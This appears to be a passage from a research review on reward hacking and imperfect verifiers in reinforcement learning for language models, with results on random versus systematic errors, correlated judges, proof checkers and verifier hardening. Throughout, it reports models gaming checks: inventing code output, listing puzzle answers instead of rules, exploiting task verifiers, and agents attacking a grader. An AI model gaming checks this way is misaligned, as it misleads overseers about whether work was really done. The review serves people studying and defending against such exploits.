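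If the model began by reproducing that mixture, multiplying the probability of every accepted output by the same factor would have left about half of its answers correct. Shared weights plausibly explain the rest of the fall, because copying the hint works on every prompt, while following the rules takes a new calculation each time. The researchers planted both the hint and the habit of copying it, so the experiment shows how far an exploit can spread once it is common, but not how often models find one unaided. In a further run, they checked a quarter of the accepted answers against the truth and used the results to correct the training, after which 95.2% of the answers were correct.

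### What makes a reward hackable

The criterion for falling correctness builds on a definition from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), in which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. One function is the true reward and the other is the proxy that the optimizer is given. If the proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one, optimizing the proxy could lower the true reward.

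Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it can give the same score to plans that the owner values differently, but it never reverses their order.

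The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 60%, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 50%. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, at 0.6 against 0.5, but its true value is lower, at 0.6 against 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that in general, among all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

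Nearly every useful verifier is therefore hackable in this sense, including those that make only false rejections. Suppose one policy always produces a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and another produces an accepted correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. The second scores higher, though it is much worse. The definition is better at showing that optimization can go wrong than at predicting whether it will, because it requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive and uses the proxy's correlation with the true reward instead.

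### When the verifier gives a score

When a verifier grades outputs on a scale, an output can score highly because it is good or because the verifier overrates it. An engineer who draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score therefore selects for both.

Reddy M and Karmakar calculate the effect when quality and score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The highest-scoring of n outputs then has an average quality of ρ times the expected maximum of the n scores, with quality and score both measured in standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 4,096 scores averages about 3.6, so a sound verifier yields a gain of about 3.6 and a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 yields about 1.8. In their simulation, the weaker verifier achieved 50.2% of the sound one's gain.

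Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the error has three times the variance of quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 4,096 outputs scores about 7.2 above average, of which 1.8 is quality and 5.4 is error. Researchers call this effect regressional because an output with an extreme score is usually closer to average in quality.

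Regressional selection wastes effort but doesn't defeat the verifier, because the quality of the chosen output still rises with n. Researchers often see true quality drop when they optimize hard against a learned reward model, and that drop must have another cause. The formula was also inaccurate where its assumptions didn't hold. In a larger program-writing experiment, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the sound verifier's gain at 4,096 candidates. Language-model judges with a correlation of 0.12 achieved 74% of that verifier's gain at 32 candidates, because they were good at picking the best program even though their scores tracked quality poorly overall.

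The replication also tested whether a better verifier only delays the failure. Quality under the weak verifier levelled off rather than collapsing, and under a stronger one it kept rising up to 4,096 candidates, the most tested. Among the language-model judges, the weaker one fell behind the true tests as the number of candidates grew from 2 to 32, while the stronger one showed no significant loss. These results suggest that the kind of verifier matters, though training for thousands of steps applies much more optimization pressure than drawing a few thousand samples.

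The worst case is when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Formally, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Height has a light tail, so two strangers with a combined height of 4.2 metres are probably both tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so two strangers with a combined wealth of ten billion dollars are probably one billionaire and one ordinary person.

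Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in a score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs above a given score falls back to the average for all outputs as that score rises. Selecting the highest scores then achieves nothing. They also show that penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy may not help. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². Raising the chance of an error above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average score, but the divergence is only about 0.01. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015. Such a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while behaving almost exactly like the starting model and being no better.

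Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. If they are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, a theorem shows that relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, although one of their tests was ambiguous. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, so the theorem may not apply. Limiting the reward to a fixed range also prevents the heavy-tailed failure, and a yes/no verdict does this automatically. Programs that report an open-ended number are at greater risk because a single bug might produce an enormous score.

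The shift in a policy's outputs during training also makes verifiers trained on examples less accurate. In a simulation in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025), a verifier trained on a narrow range of the starting policy's outputs became inaccurate on the outputs of the policy trained against it.

### If there is nothing to find

All these mechanisms multiply, spread or select errors that favour wrong outputs, so they can't operate if the verifier has no false acceptances. More optimization then only raises the share of correct outputs. If the harder task above had no exploits but still had 0.001% correct outputs, a factor of 1,000 would raise the correct share to about 1%, and a factor of a million would raise it to 91%.

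Some experiments support this. Reddy M and Karmakar ran a search that kept changing a program to raise its score. It reached a quality of 0.87 against a verifier that ran the program, but against a fixed learned scorer it got stuck at about 0.18 within roughly the first 15 of 250 steps. Here too, the first verifier's own measure defined quality. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) tested a more realistic case, in which a formal verifier had to prove that a model's programs met their specifications. Training reward and the share of successful proofs on unseen tasks rose together. On one task, repairing the annotations that such proofs need, the success rate rose from 3.1% to 68.8%. But success on unseen tasks still meant acceptance by a formal verifier, so a flaw in the verifier or the specifications could have raised both the reward and the success rate.

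Almost none of the model's first attempts at that repair task passed, so nearly all of the early reward came from partial credit for proving some of the required conditions. Partial credit is useful for training, but the optimizer is then no longer maximising the verifier's exact verdict. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this risk in training on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Rewards could rise because a program was merely well formed, because the model exploited features of the prompt, or because it changed the problem to be verified in a way that got past the checks against cheating. The reward can therefore have false acceptances even when the formal verifier is sound.

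The reply also covers only the answers that the verifier accepts. A sound verifier can still reject correct answers, and training against it may make the model produce fewer of them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that total correctness falls if the share of rejected correct answers shrinks faster than the share of accepted ones grows. A model trained only on formal proofs might get worse at good arguments that nobody can formalise, even though every accepted proof is valid.

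The claim that enough optimization defeats any fixed verifier is too strong as a general rule. It holds for verifiers that check whether an output is what a user wants, the kind the Qwen team studied, because they always accept some outputs the user would reject. An exact verifier can still fail through its implementation, because a stronger optimizer can reach more of the trusted base. The agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, targeted their grader. A verifier can therefore become less reliable as the systems it checks improve, even if its code never changes.

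## The case that the kind of error matters more than its rate

A third view holds that almost every verifier makes errors, and that their rate matters less than whether the optimizer can learn to cause them. Suppose a teacher marks one exam answer in five wrongly, at random. Students still get the best marks by learning the material. Suppose another teacher marks perfectly, except that any answer citing the teacher's own book gets full marks. If few students cite the book at first, this teacher's error rate is close to zero, but once students learn about the exception, they can get full marks without studying.

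In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic verifier errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. It is systematic if its probability depends on some other feature of the question or output, such as a keyword, a format or closeness to the right number. Random error rates stay constant during training, while systematic error rates can change because the model may learn to trigger or avoid the errors.

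### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier makes only random errors. As in the odds formula, it accepts a correct output with probability c and a wrong one with probability f, so its false rejection rate is 1 − c. If an acceptance earns a reward of 1, correct outputs earn c on average and wrong ones earn f. The difference is

J = c − f = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate),

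which statisticians call Youden's index. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the average reward as J times the true reward, plus f.

A common RLVR method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Every answer's expected reward contains the same f, so f cancels in the comparison and only J remains.

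If a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is 0.5. In a group of eight answers, two of them correct, the correct answers earn 0.8 on average, the wrong ones 0.3, and the group 0.425. A correct answer is therefore 0.375 above the group average and a wrong one 0.125 below it. With an exact verifier these gaps would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the noisy verifier halves the training signal but keeps its direction. If both error rates are 50%, correct and wrong answers both earn 0.5 on average and the model learns nothing. If both are 60%, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

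Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for p, the share of wrong answers to a question:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J alone decides the direction. When J is positive, p falls towards zero, and noise changes only the speed; Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Their formulas for late training are less reassuring. With an exact verifier p eventually falls as 1/t², but with any false rejections it falls only as 1/t. Cutting the wrong answers from 1% to 0.1% then takes ten times as many steps in total, rather than about three times as many. The equation also gives no help with a question that the model never answers correctly, because training has nothing to strengthen.

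Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and its accuracy switched from rising to falling where J crossed zero. Gupta and Joshi add that at a J of 0.3, the model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. So in a run of fixed length, noise reduced accuracy, and false acceptances reduced it more than J predicts.

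A verifier that is good enough for training may still be nearly useless for judging one surprising result. If 1% of proposals are correct, a proposal that passes the verifier with a J of 0.5 has less than a 3% chance of being correct. Training can work with such verdicts because it averages over thousands of them.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

The most striking evidence that training can tolerate wrong rewards comes from a 2025 experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. They reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J just 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only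 slower learning.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on short Python exercises. For each question, with a given probability, they reversed every test verdict on all the answers. On average, the trained model scored within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% it reached without noise for noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. Its score fell substantially at noise rates of 40% and above. The title is stronger than these data justify, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

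The pattern of random errors also mattered. At a 10% noise rate, reversing verdicts for whole groups lowered the best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while reversing them for single answers lowered it to 86.4%, though only two runs support the second figure. This might happen because, if the verifier wrongly accepts every answer in a group of eight wrong ones, none stands out and the model does not change. If it wrongly accepts only one, that answer looks like the group's only success, and training strengthens it.

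Other researchers measured much larger losses. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, depending heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement between the results to the training set-up. El Mansouri's team trained for a fixed time, penalized moving away from the starting policy, and left out the usual limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

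The penalty alone can make random errors permanently lower the share of correct answers, rather than only delay its rise. With an exact verifier, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by the previous section's factor of e^(1/β), but random errors reduce that factor to e^(J/β). Suppose e^(1/β) is 1,000 and 1% of answers are correct at the start. An exact verifier raises the share to 91%. If J is 0.5, the factor falls to about 32 and the final share to 24%, and further training does not raise it.

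### Planted triggers

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose true answers are easy to compute, so the researchers could track real accuracy alongside the reward. They took an exact verifier, added one kind of error to it, and trained two models for 500 steps. The smaller model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, answered 20.6% of new questions correctly before training and 85.6% after training with the exact verifier. It still reached 82.2% when trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random.

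In the next runs the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped at 64.3%. The model learned to open with the word and then did the sum, usually correctly, but once every answer was rewarded, the reward could no longer improve its accuracy. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, far below the untrained model's. The model learned to write a piece of code and then invent its output. Two other models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

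The theory of random errors cannot explain this collapse. Both verifiers accepted every correct answer, so J was 1 − f and could not be negative. But J compares correct answers with wrong ones, while training strengthens habits, and the same habit can produce both kinds of answer. At the start, writing code earned a reward every time, while working through the sum earned one about a fifth of the time.

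Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases to see which triggers do harm. For each phrase, they measured how often it appeared before training and its conditional advantage, which is how much higher the exact verifier scored answers containing the phrase, on average, than other answers to the same question.

| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
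|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A phrase common among bad answers led the model to repeat its instructions instead of solving the sum. An equally bad but rarer phrase did no damage, because training on correct answers eliminated it before it could spread. Phrases that accompanied good answers stalled progress whether they were rare or common.

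None of this shows in the initial error rate. At the start of training, at most about 16% of wrong answers contained "reason step by", so J was at least 0.84, and the model still collapsed. The same model reached 87.4% with random false acceptances at 50%, where J is 0.5. In another test, the verifier accepted any number close enough to the right one, above or below, and accuracy levelled off. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on one side only, it made strictly fewer errors but the models did worse, probably because the one-sided rule trained them to overshoot or undershoot.

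J can also be too pessimistic. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything and J was close to zero. The smaller model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. The larger model learned to fool the program that detected the language.

The effect of an error also depends on how reliably the verifier rewards it and on the optimizer. When the verifier rewarded "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was close to normal. The verifier always rewarded correct answers, so learning the sums was still the better strategy. An instruction-tuned model, already trained to follow requests, never wrote "python", so the verifier that ruined the other models didn't harm it. But the same model collapsed under most of the rules that accepted near misses, probably because it could already produce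 them easily.

Using the exact verifier on one step in ten was enough to make performance improve late instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

### A test suite with natural gaps

Planted triggers show what can happen, but real verifiers have gaps that nobody designed. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied such gaps in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and the margin for success before seeing the results. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, one rewarded using the original tests and the other using a stricter set of about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang repeated the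 comparison five times, and then with two other models.

The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the model trained on the stricter ones. On 292 held-out exercises, where the stricter kind of test was used to score both models, it scored only 0.20 points lower. The 90% interval ran from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower, well within the preregistered margin of 1.5 points.

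False acceptances also did not become more common during training. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests both early in training and at the end. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. On the exercise that contributed the most false acceptances, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. This fits the previous section's account of shared weights, because a gap in the tests for one exercise rewards mistakes that are not rewarded on the next.

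Zhang could also predict which exercises would produce false acceptances. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Across exercises, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false acceptances during training. On the 77 exercises that the count marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Someone who needs one particular program to work therefore has reason to distrust a pass on those 77, even though the false acceptances did little harm to training.

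### What the survey reconciles

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error determines the kind of outcome training has, and its rate determines how severe that outcome is. Random errors mostly delay learning. False acceptances that the model can trigger cause plateaus or collapse, including in training against language-model judges. Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger, such as Zhang's, erode accuracy gradually or do limited damage.

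This distinction explains how Plesner and colleagues could call an imperfect verifier good enough while Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time the model was trained on a question, so mistakes tended to cancel out. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model tended to give, so training rewarded the same mistake every time. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

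In one result that the survey leaves open, random rewards, with a J of zero, raised one mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on newer problems. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A rising score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a verifier's errors are harmless.

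Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from a single controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, and they compare the direction of results across studies rather than their size. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most set mathematical tasks. The view that the kind of error matters more than its rate is well supported for small models over a few hundred steps. It is also easier to apply in hindsight, because engineers can measure the frequency and conditional advantage of a trigger only if they know about it, and nobody has a list of all the triggers in a real verifier.

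### What a decisive run would have to show

It is still unclear whether a model that is too weak to trigger some of a verifier's errors will begin to trigger them as it improves. Zhang doubled the training to 800 steps for two of the three models and found no growth in false acceptances, but the test was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of them. Both models were small, and the exercises were the same. Gupta and Joshi cite some evidence that stronger models might trigger more errors. A language-model verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one, though that comparison did not involve training.

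A long run with a frontier model could settle the matter if it compared a verifier that makes natural errors with a stricter one at equal cost, on tasks where correct answers are rare. Researchers would have to predict before the run which errors the model would exploit, then measure both error rates on its current outputs throughout, using checks that never affect the reward. The view would gain strong support if true accuracy kept rising despite many false acceptances, and if any exploits that appeared were the predicted ones. It would count against the view if errors that were harmless at first began to spread. Zhang identifies one warning sign as a growing share of questions on which every answer the verifier accepts is wrong.

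Even counting the false acceptances would be difficult. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of the first model's rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests, to separate the ones that were really wrong from those that failed because of faulty tests or disputed conventions. Even for these short Python exercises, the share judged really wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% over successive rounds of review.

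## The case for judging a result by checks the optimizer never saw

A fourth view is that passing a verifier is weak evidence once something has searched for outputs that pass it, however low the verifier's error rate was before the search. On this view, a surprising result deserves belief if it survives a second check that played no part in the search. Suppose a customer spends a week finding foreign coins that fit one vending machine. That search did not favour coins that look right to a bank clerk, so the clerk may catch nearly all of them, even if the clerk judges weight less accurately than the machine.

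The search pushes the verifier it optimizes against towards its worst-case error. It doesn't select outputs for passing a second check that it never saw, so the error rate engineers measured for that check on ordinary outputs may still apply.

### How much a second check adds

By the odds formula, outputs that pass the first check are correct with odds of gc to (1 − g)f, where g is again the share of proposals that are correct. Suppose a second check accepts correct outputs with probability c₂ and wrong ones with probability f₂, whether or not they passed the first. The odds then become

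gc / ((1 − g)f) × c₂/f₂.

In the earlier example with one correct proposal in ten thousand, 100 correct proposals and nearly 10,000 wrong ones passed the first check. If a second check accepts 90% of correct proposals and 0.1% of wrong ones, 90 correct and about 10 wrong proposals pass both. The second check multiplies the odds of correctness by 900, so a result that passes both checks is 90% likely to be correct.

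The multiplication is valid only if the two checks make unrelated errors. If some wrong proposals pass the first check because of a flaw that the second check shares, they will always pass the second check too.

| Share of the first check's false acceptances that exploit a shared flaw | Wrong proposals that pass both | Correct proposals that pass both | Chance that a result is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
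| None | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 1% | 110 | 90 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,010 | 90 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 90 | 1% |

Removing every false acceptance that the second check doesn't share with the first would hardly help. In the 1% row, it would raise the chance only from 45% to 47%.

### Challenges drawn after the answer

Interactive proofs avoid this problem because the verifier creates the independence itself. Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 method picks a random column r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes at most about three million multiplications.

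If C is right, the two results always agree. If C contains a wrong number, they differ at least half the time. With every other entry of r fixed, switching the entry that the wrong number multiplies between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can agree for at most one of the two settings. Each new random column at least halves the chance that a wrong C goes undetected, and after twenty columns that chance is below one in a million.

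The program must commit to C before the verifier draws the columns. If it had the first column in advance, it could place its errors wherever that column has a zero, and the check would find nothing. With twenty published columns, it could still produce a wrong C that passes every time. A fixed test suite has the same weakness, because anyone who has the tests can prepare for them.

Few claims are structured so that a random question will expose any error with a known probability. For most tasks, people have to look for a second check whose errors seem unrelated to those of the first.

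### The same puzzle with new names

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) presents a check the optimizer never saw for puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker tests whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. An answer that merely lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, though it contains no rule.

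Isomorphic perturbation testing checks the same answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours, lengths and directions. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of trains fails because the trains it names no longer exist.

On the 250 hardest puzzles, 184 answers (74%) from GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the original check and failed the renamed one. The model found a working rule for about 3% of the puzzles, so about 4% of the answers that passed the original check were rules. The full-size GPT-5 solved half of the same puzzles, and only one of its answers passed the original check and failed the renamed one, so about 99% of its passing answers were rules. Because both models were tested on the same puzzles with the same verifier, no one could have told from the original verdicts alone how much to trust a pass from either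 model.

Lists became more common as the puzzles got harder and as the model had more computation. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 mini produced none at its low reasoning setting and 59 at its high one. Some lists were phrased as general rules but named particular cars. Helff and colleagues found no lists from the models they classed as trained without verifiable rewards, although they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

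Renaming exposes only answers that depend on names. It doesn't change colours or lengths, so an answer that described each eastbound train by its full combination of these could pass both checks without capturing a general pattern.

Hidden tests do a similar job for programs. *X-Coder* (2026) trained a language model on programming-contest problems, examined 700 of its answers and found signs of an exploit in 60. Most of these used memorised sample inputs and outputs. Fifty-nine failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct algorithm. This is good evidence that hidden tests catch answers that use memorised samples, but a program with a subtler fault might pass them.

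### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language-model judges from different companies seem like natural second checks for one another. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

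effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 1/r, so even a very large panel of similar judges would supply only about 2.6 effective votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers. Some of these shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many items. But the panel also had only about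 two effective votes on a test of which of two responses is better.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the most accurate judges shared the most errors. Three frontier models from different companies picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A judge with 92% accuracy has odds of 11.5 to 1 of being right. If a second, independent judge of equal accuracy agreed, the odds would rise to about 130 to 1. With a correlation of 0.56, the second judge repeats the first one's mistake about 60% of the time, so its agreement raises the odds only to about 19 to 1.

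A weaker judge can add almost as much. The smaller open-weight models in the study were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the frontier models. Agreement from one of them would raise the odds to about 17 to 1. Adding five such judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, while the three frontier judges alone reached 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues caution that effective votes measure independent information and do not predict a panel's accuracy.

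Even a judge that played no part in training may be fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model against judges that reason before they grade. The model then won 89.6% of creative writing comparisons scored by a separate judge, the researchers' standard, because its outputs fooled that judge too.

### Several kernels for one proof

In *Who Watches the Provers?* (March 2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, argues that independently written proof-checking kernels are unlikely to share a mistake, so a false proof that gets past one should fail in another. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* supports this argument. Versions of Lean's official kernel up to 4.33.0 accepted this proof of a contradiction, but kernels that worked out the data type's induction rule themselves rejected it.

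Checkers do sometimes share mistakes, though. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that compares proof checkers, lists 36 of them and tests each on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel now rejects all 97, but six checkers accept the same invalid proof. Two of the six are variants of others, so about four separate projects share a flaw. The site also offers its tests to people writing new kernels, so a perfect score is weaker evidence for a kernel whose author used them.

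An attacker can fool several proof checkers even if they share no flaw. The Lean release notes describe a proof that exploited one bug in the official kernel and a different bug in a second checker. Checking a proof with several kernels therefore protects well against honest mistakes but less well against a search that can test its proofs on all of them, and it doesn't help if the theorem is misstated.

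### Repairing verifiers before stronger models arrive

It is unclear whether engineers can find and repair exploits before optimizers find them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, began by asking three frontier models to pass the verifiers of 1,860 computer tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%, without access to the verifiers' code. One task had three unrelated exploits, so blocking one would have left the other two open.

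The repair process starts by moving the verifier to a separate sandbox, which receives only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna on most of the tasks, then reads the verifier's code and looks for an exploit. If it finds one, a fixer proposes a patch, which must pass three tests:

- A reviewer confirms that the patch doesn't weaken or change the task.
- Every known legitimate solution still passes.
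- A new solver, without access to the verifier's code or a reference solution, can still complete the task.

The attacker then starts again on the repaired verifier, for up to 15 rounds. For the final evaluation, the team used three stronger models that it had not used in the repairs. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench.

| Attempts that succeeded | Original verifiers | After separation | After repairs |
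|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with a guide to known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs were effective against an attacker that didn't know how the verifier worked, but when the attacker could read the code, nearly two-thirds of attacks still succeeded after 15 rounds. The first two rounds lowered this rate by 19 points, and the other thirteen lowered it by only 14 more. A single repair based on a batch of collected attacks, with the same tests for patches, did worse and left the rate at 83.3%.

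Testing the patches reduced security somewhat. Attacks with the code succeeded 63.1% of the time with the tests and 57.5% without them. But honest attempts succeeded only 71.2% of the time without the tests. When its patches aren't tested, a fixer can block exploits by rejecting correct work.

These results show that weaker models can remove many flaws before a stronger model encounters them. They don't show that repairs can keep up with a model in training, which may make millions of attempts and learn how the verifier behaves without reading its code. Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. Judges have proved hard to repair permanently. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, retraining a judge on known triggers reduced its average false acceptances during a model's training from 655 to 42. A new search then found other triggers, which the repaired judges accepted 8.75%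 to 31% of the time.

Another approach is to look for broken tasks before any agent starts work. Sometimes a task's tests contradict its description, so an agent can pass only by doing something other than what the user asked. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses one agent to translate the description into a formal specification without access to the tests, and another to translate the tests. A third agent connects the two, and Lean's kernel checks a proof that no program can satisfy both. Hiding the tests from the first agent matters because a wrong test might otherwise influence the specification meant to expose it.

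The SpecGuard evaluation used 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench whose tests had been deliberately corrupted. SpecGuard detected the most conflicts, 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected 57.0% but produced the most formal proofs, for 51.1% of the tasks. It also wrongly cleared 8.1% of the broken tasks with Sol, compared with 39.8% for a panel of language-model judgments. Part of that advantage came from SpecGuard giving no verdict on another 34.9%.

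SpecGuard also raised a false alarm on 6.0% of the uncorrupted tasks, compared with 2.3% for the judges. An alarm with Sol therefore multiplies the odds that a task is broken by 57.0/6.0, or 9.5. If 5% of tasks were broken, about one alarm in three would be right. The proofs are stronger evidence, but they apply to the translations, which may not be faithful. When Biyani and Dvijotham inspected 60 certified conflicts, they judged 52 of the translations faithful, two weak and six spurious. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard reported nine, missed one and gave no verdict on twelve.

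### When the second check joins the search

A second check loses its value once its results influence the search. In the earlier example, 90 correct and 10 wrong proposals passed both checks. If trainers reward the optimizer for passing both, it will produce more outputs like those hundred. All of them pass the second check, right or wrong, so passing it no longer changes the odds that an output is correct, which it previously multiplied by 900.

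Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one using the original checker and the other using renamed puzzles. From about step 250, the first copy's reward kept rising while its score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero. Renaming had removed the incentive to write lists, but the near-zero gap couldn't reveal an exploit that survives renaming, because the reward and the test were now the same check, so detecting one would take a third check.

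A check can lose its value even if researchers never train on it. If they discard every model that fails a private test and try again, they are selecting for models that pass. Leaderboard test sets lose their value in the same way. One safeguard is to record violations without letting them affect the reward. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games and had a hidden detector record when a model used one. Twelve models did so in about 17% of runs on average. The detector recognises only the planted exploits, and it stays unseen only if nobody trains or selects models on its records.

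Freivalds' matrix check stays reliable as a training reward because the verifier draws new random columns for every answer. A wrong matrix might pass once by luck, but it will almost certainly fail the next time, so the optimizer can't learn to exploit the lucky pass.

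## Whether proof checkers stay sound when AI searches for their bugs

Unlike Freivalds' matrix check, a proof checker uses no random numbers, so an optimizer can learn to repeat any invalid proof the checker accepts. In 2026, several people used language models to search for such proofs, and the models found some.

### From source text to kernel

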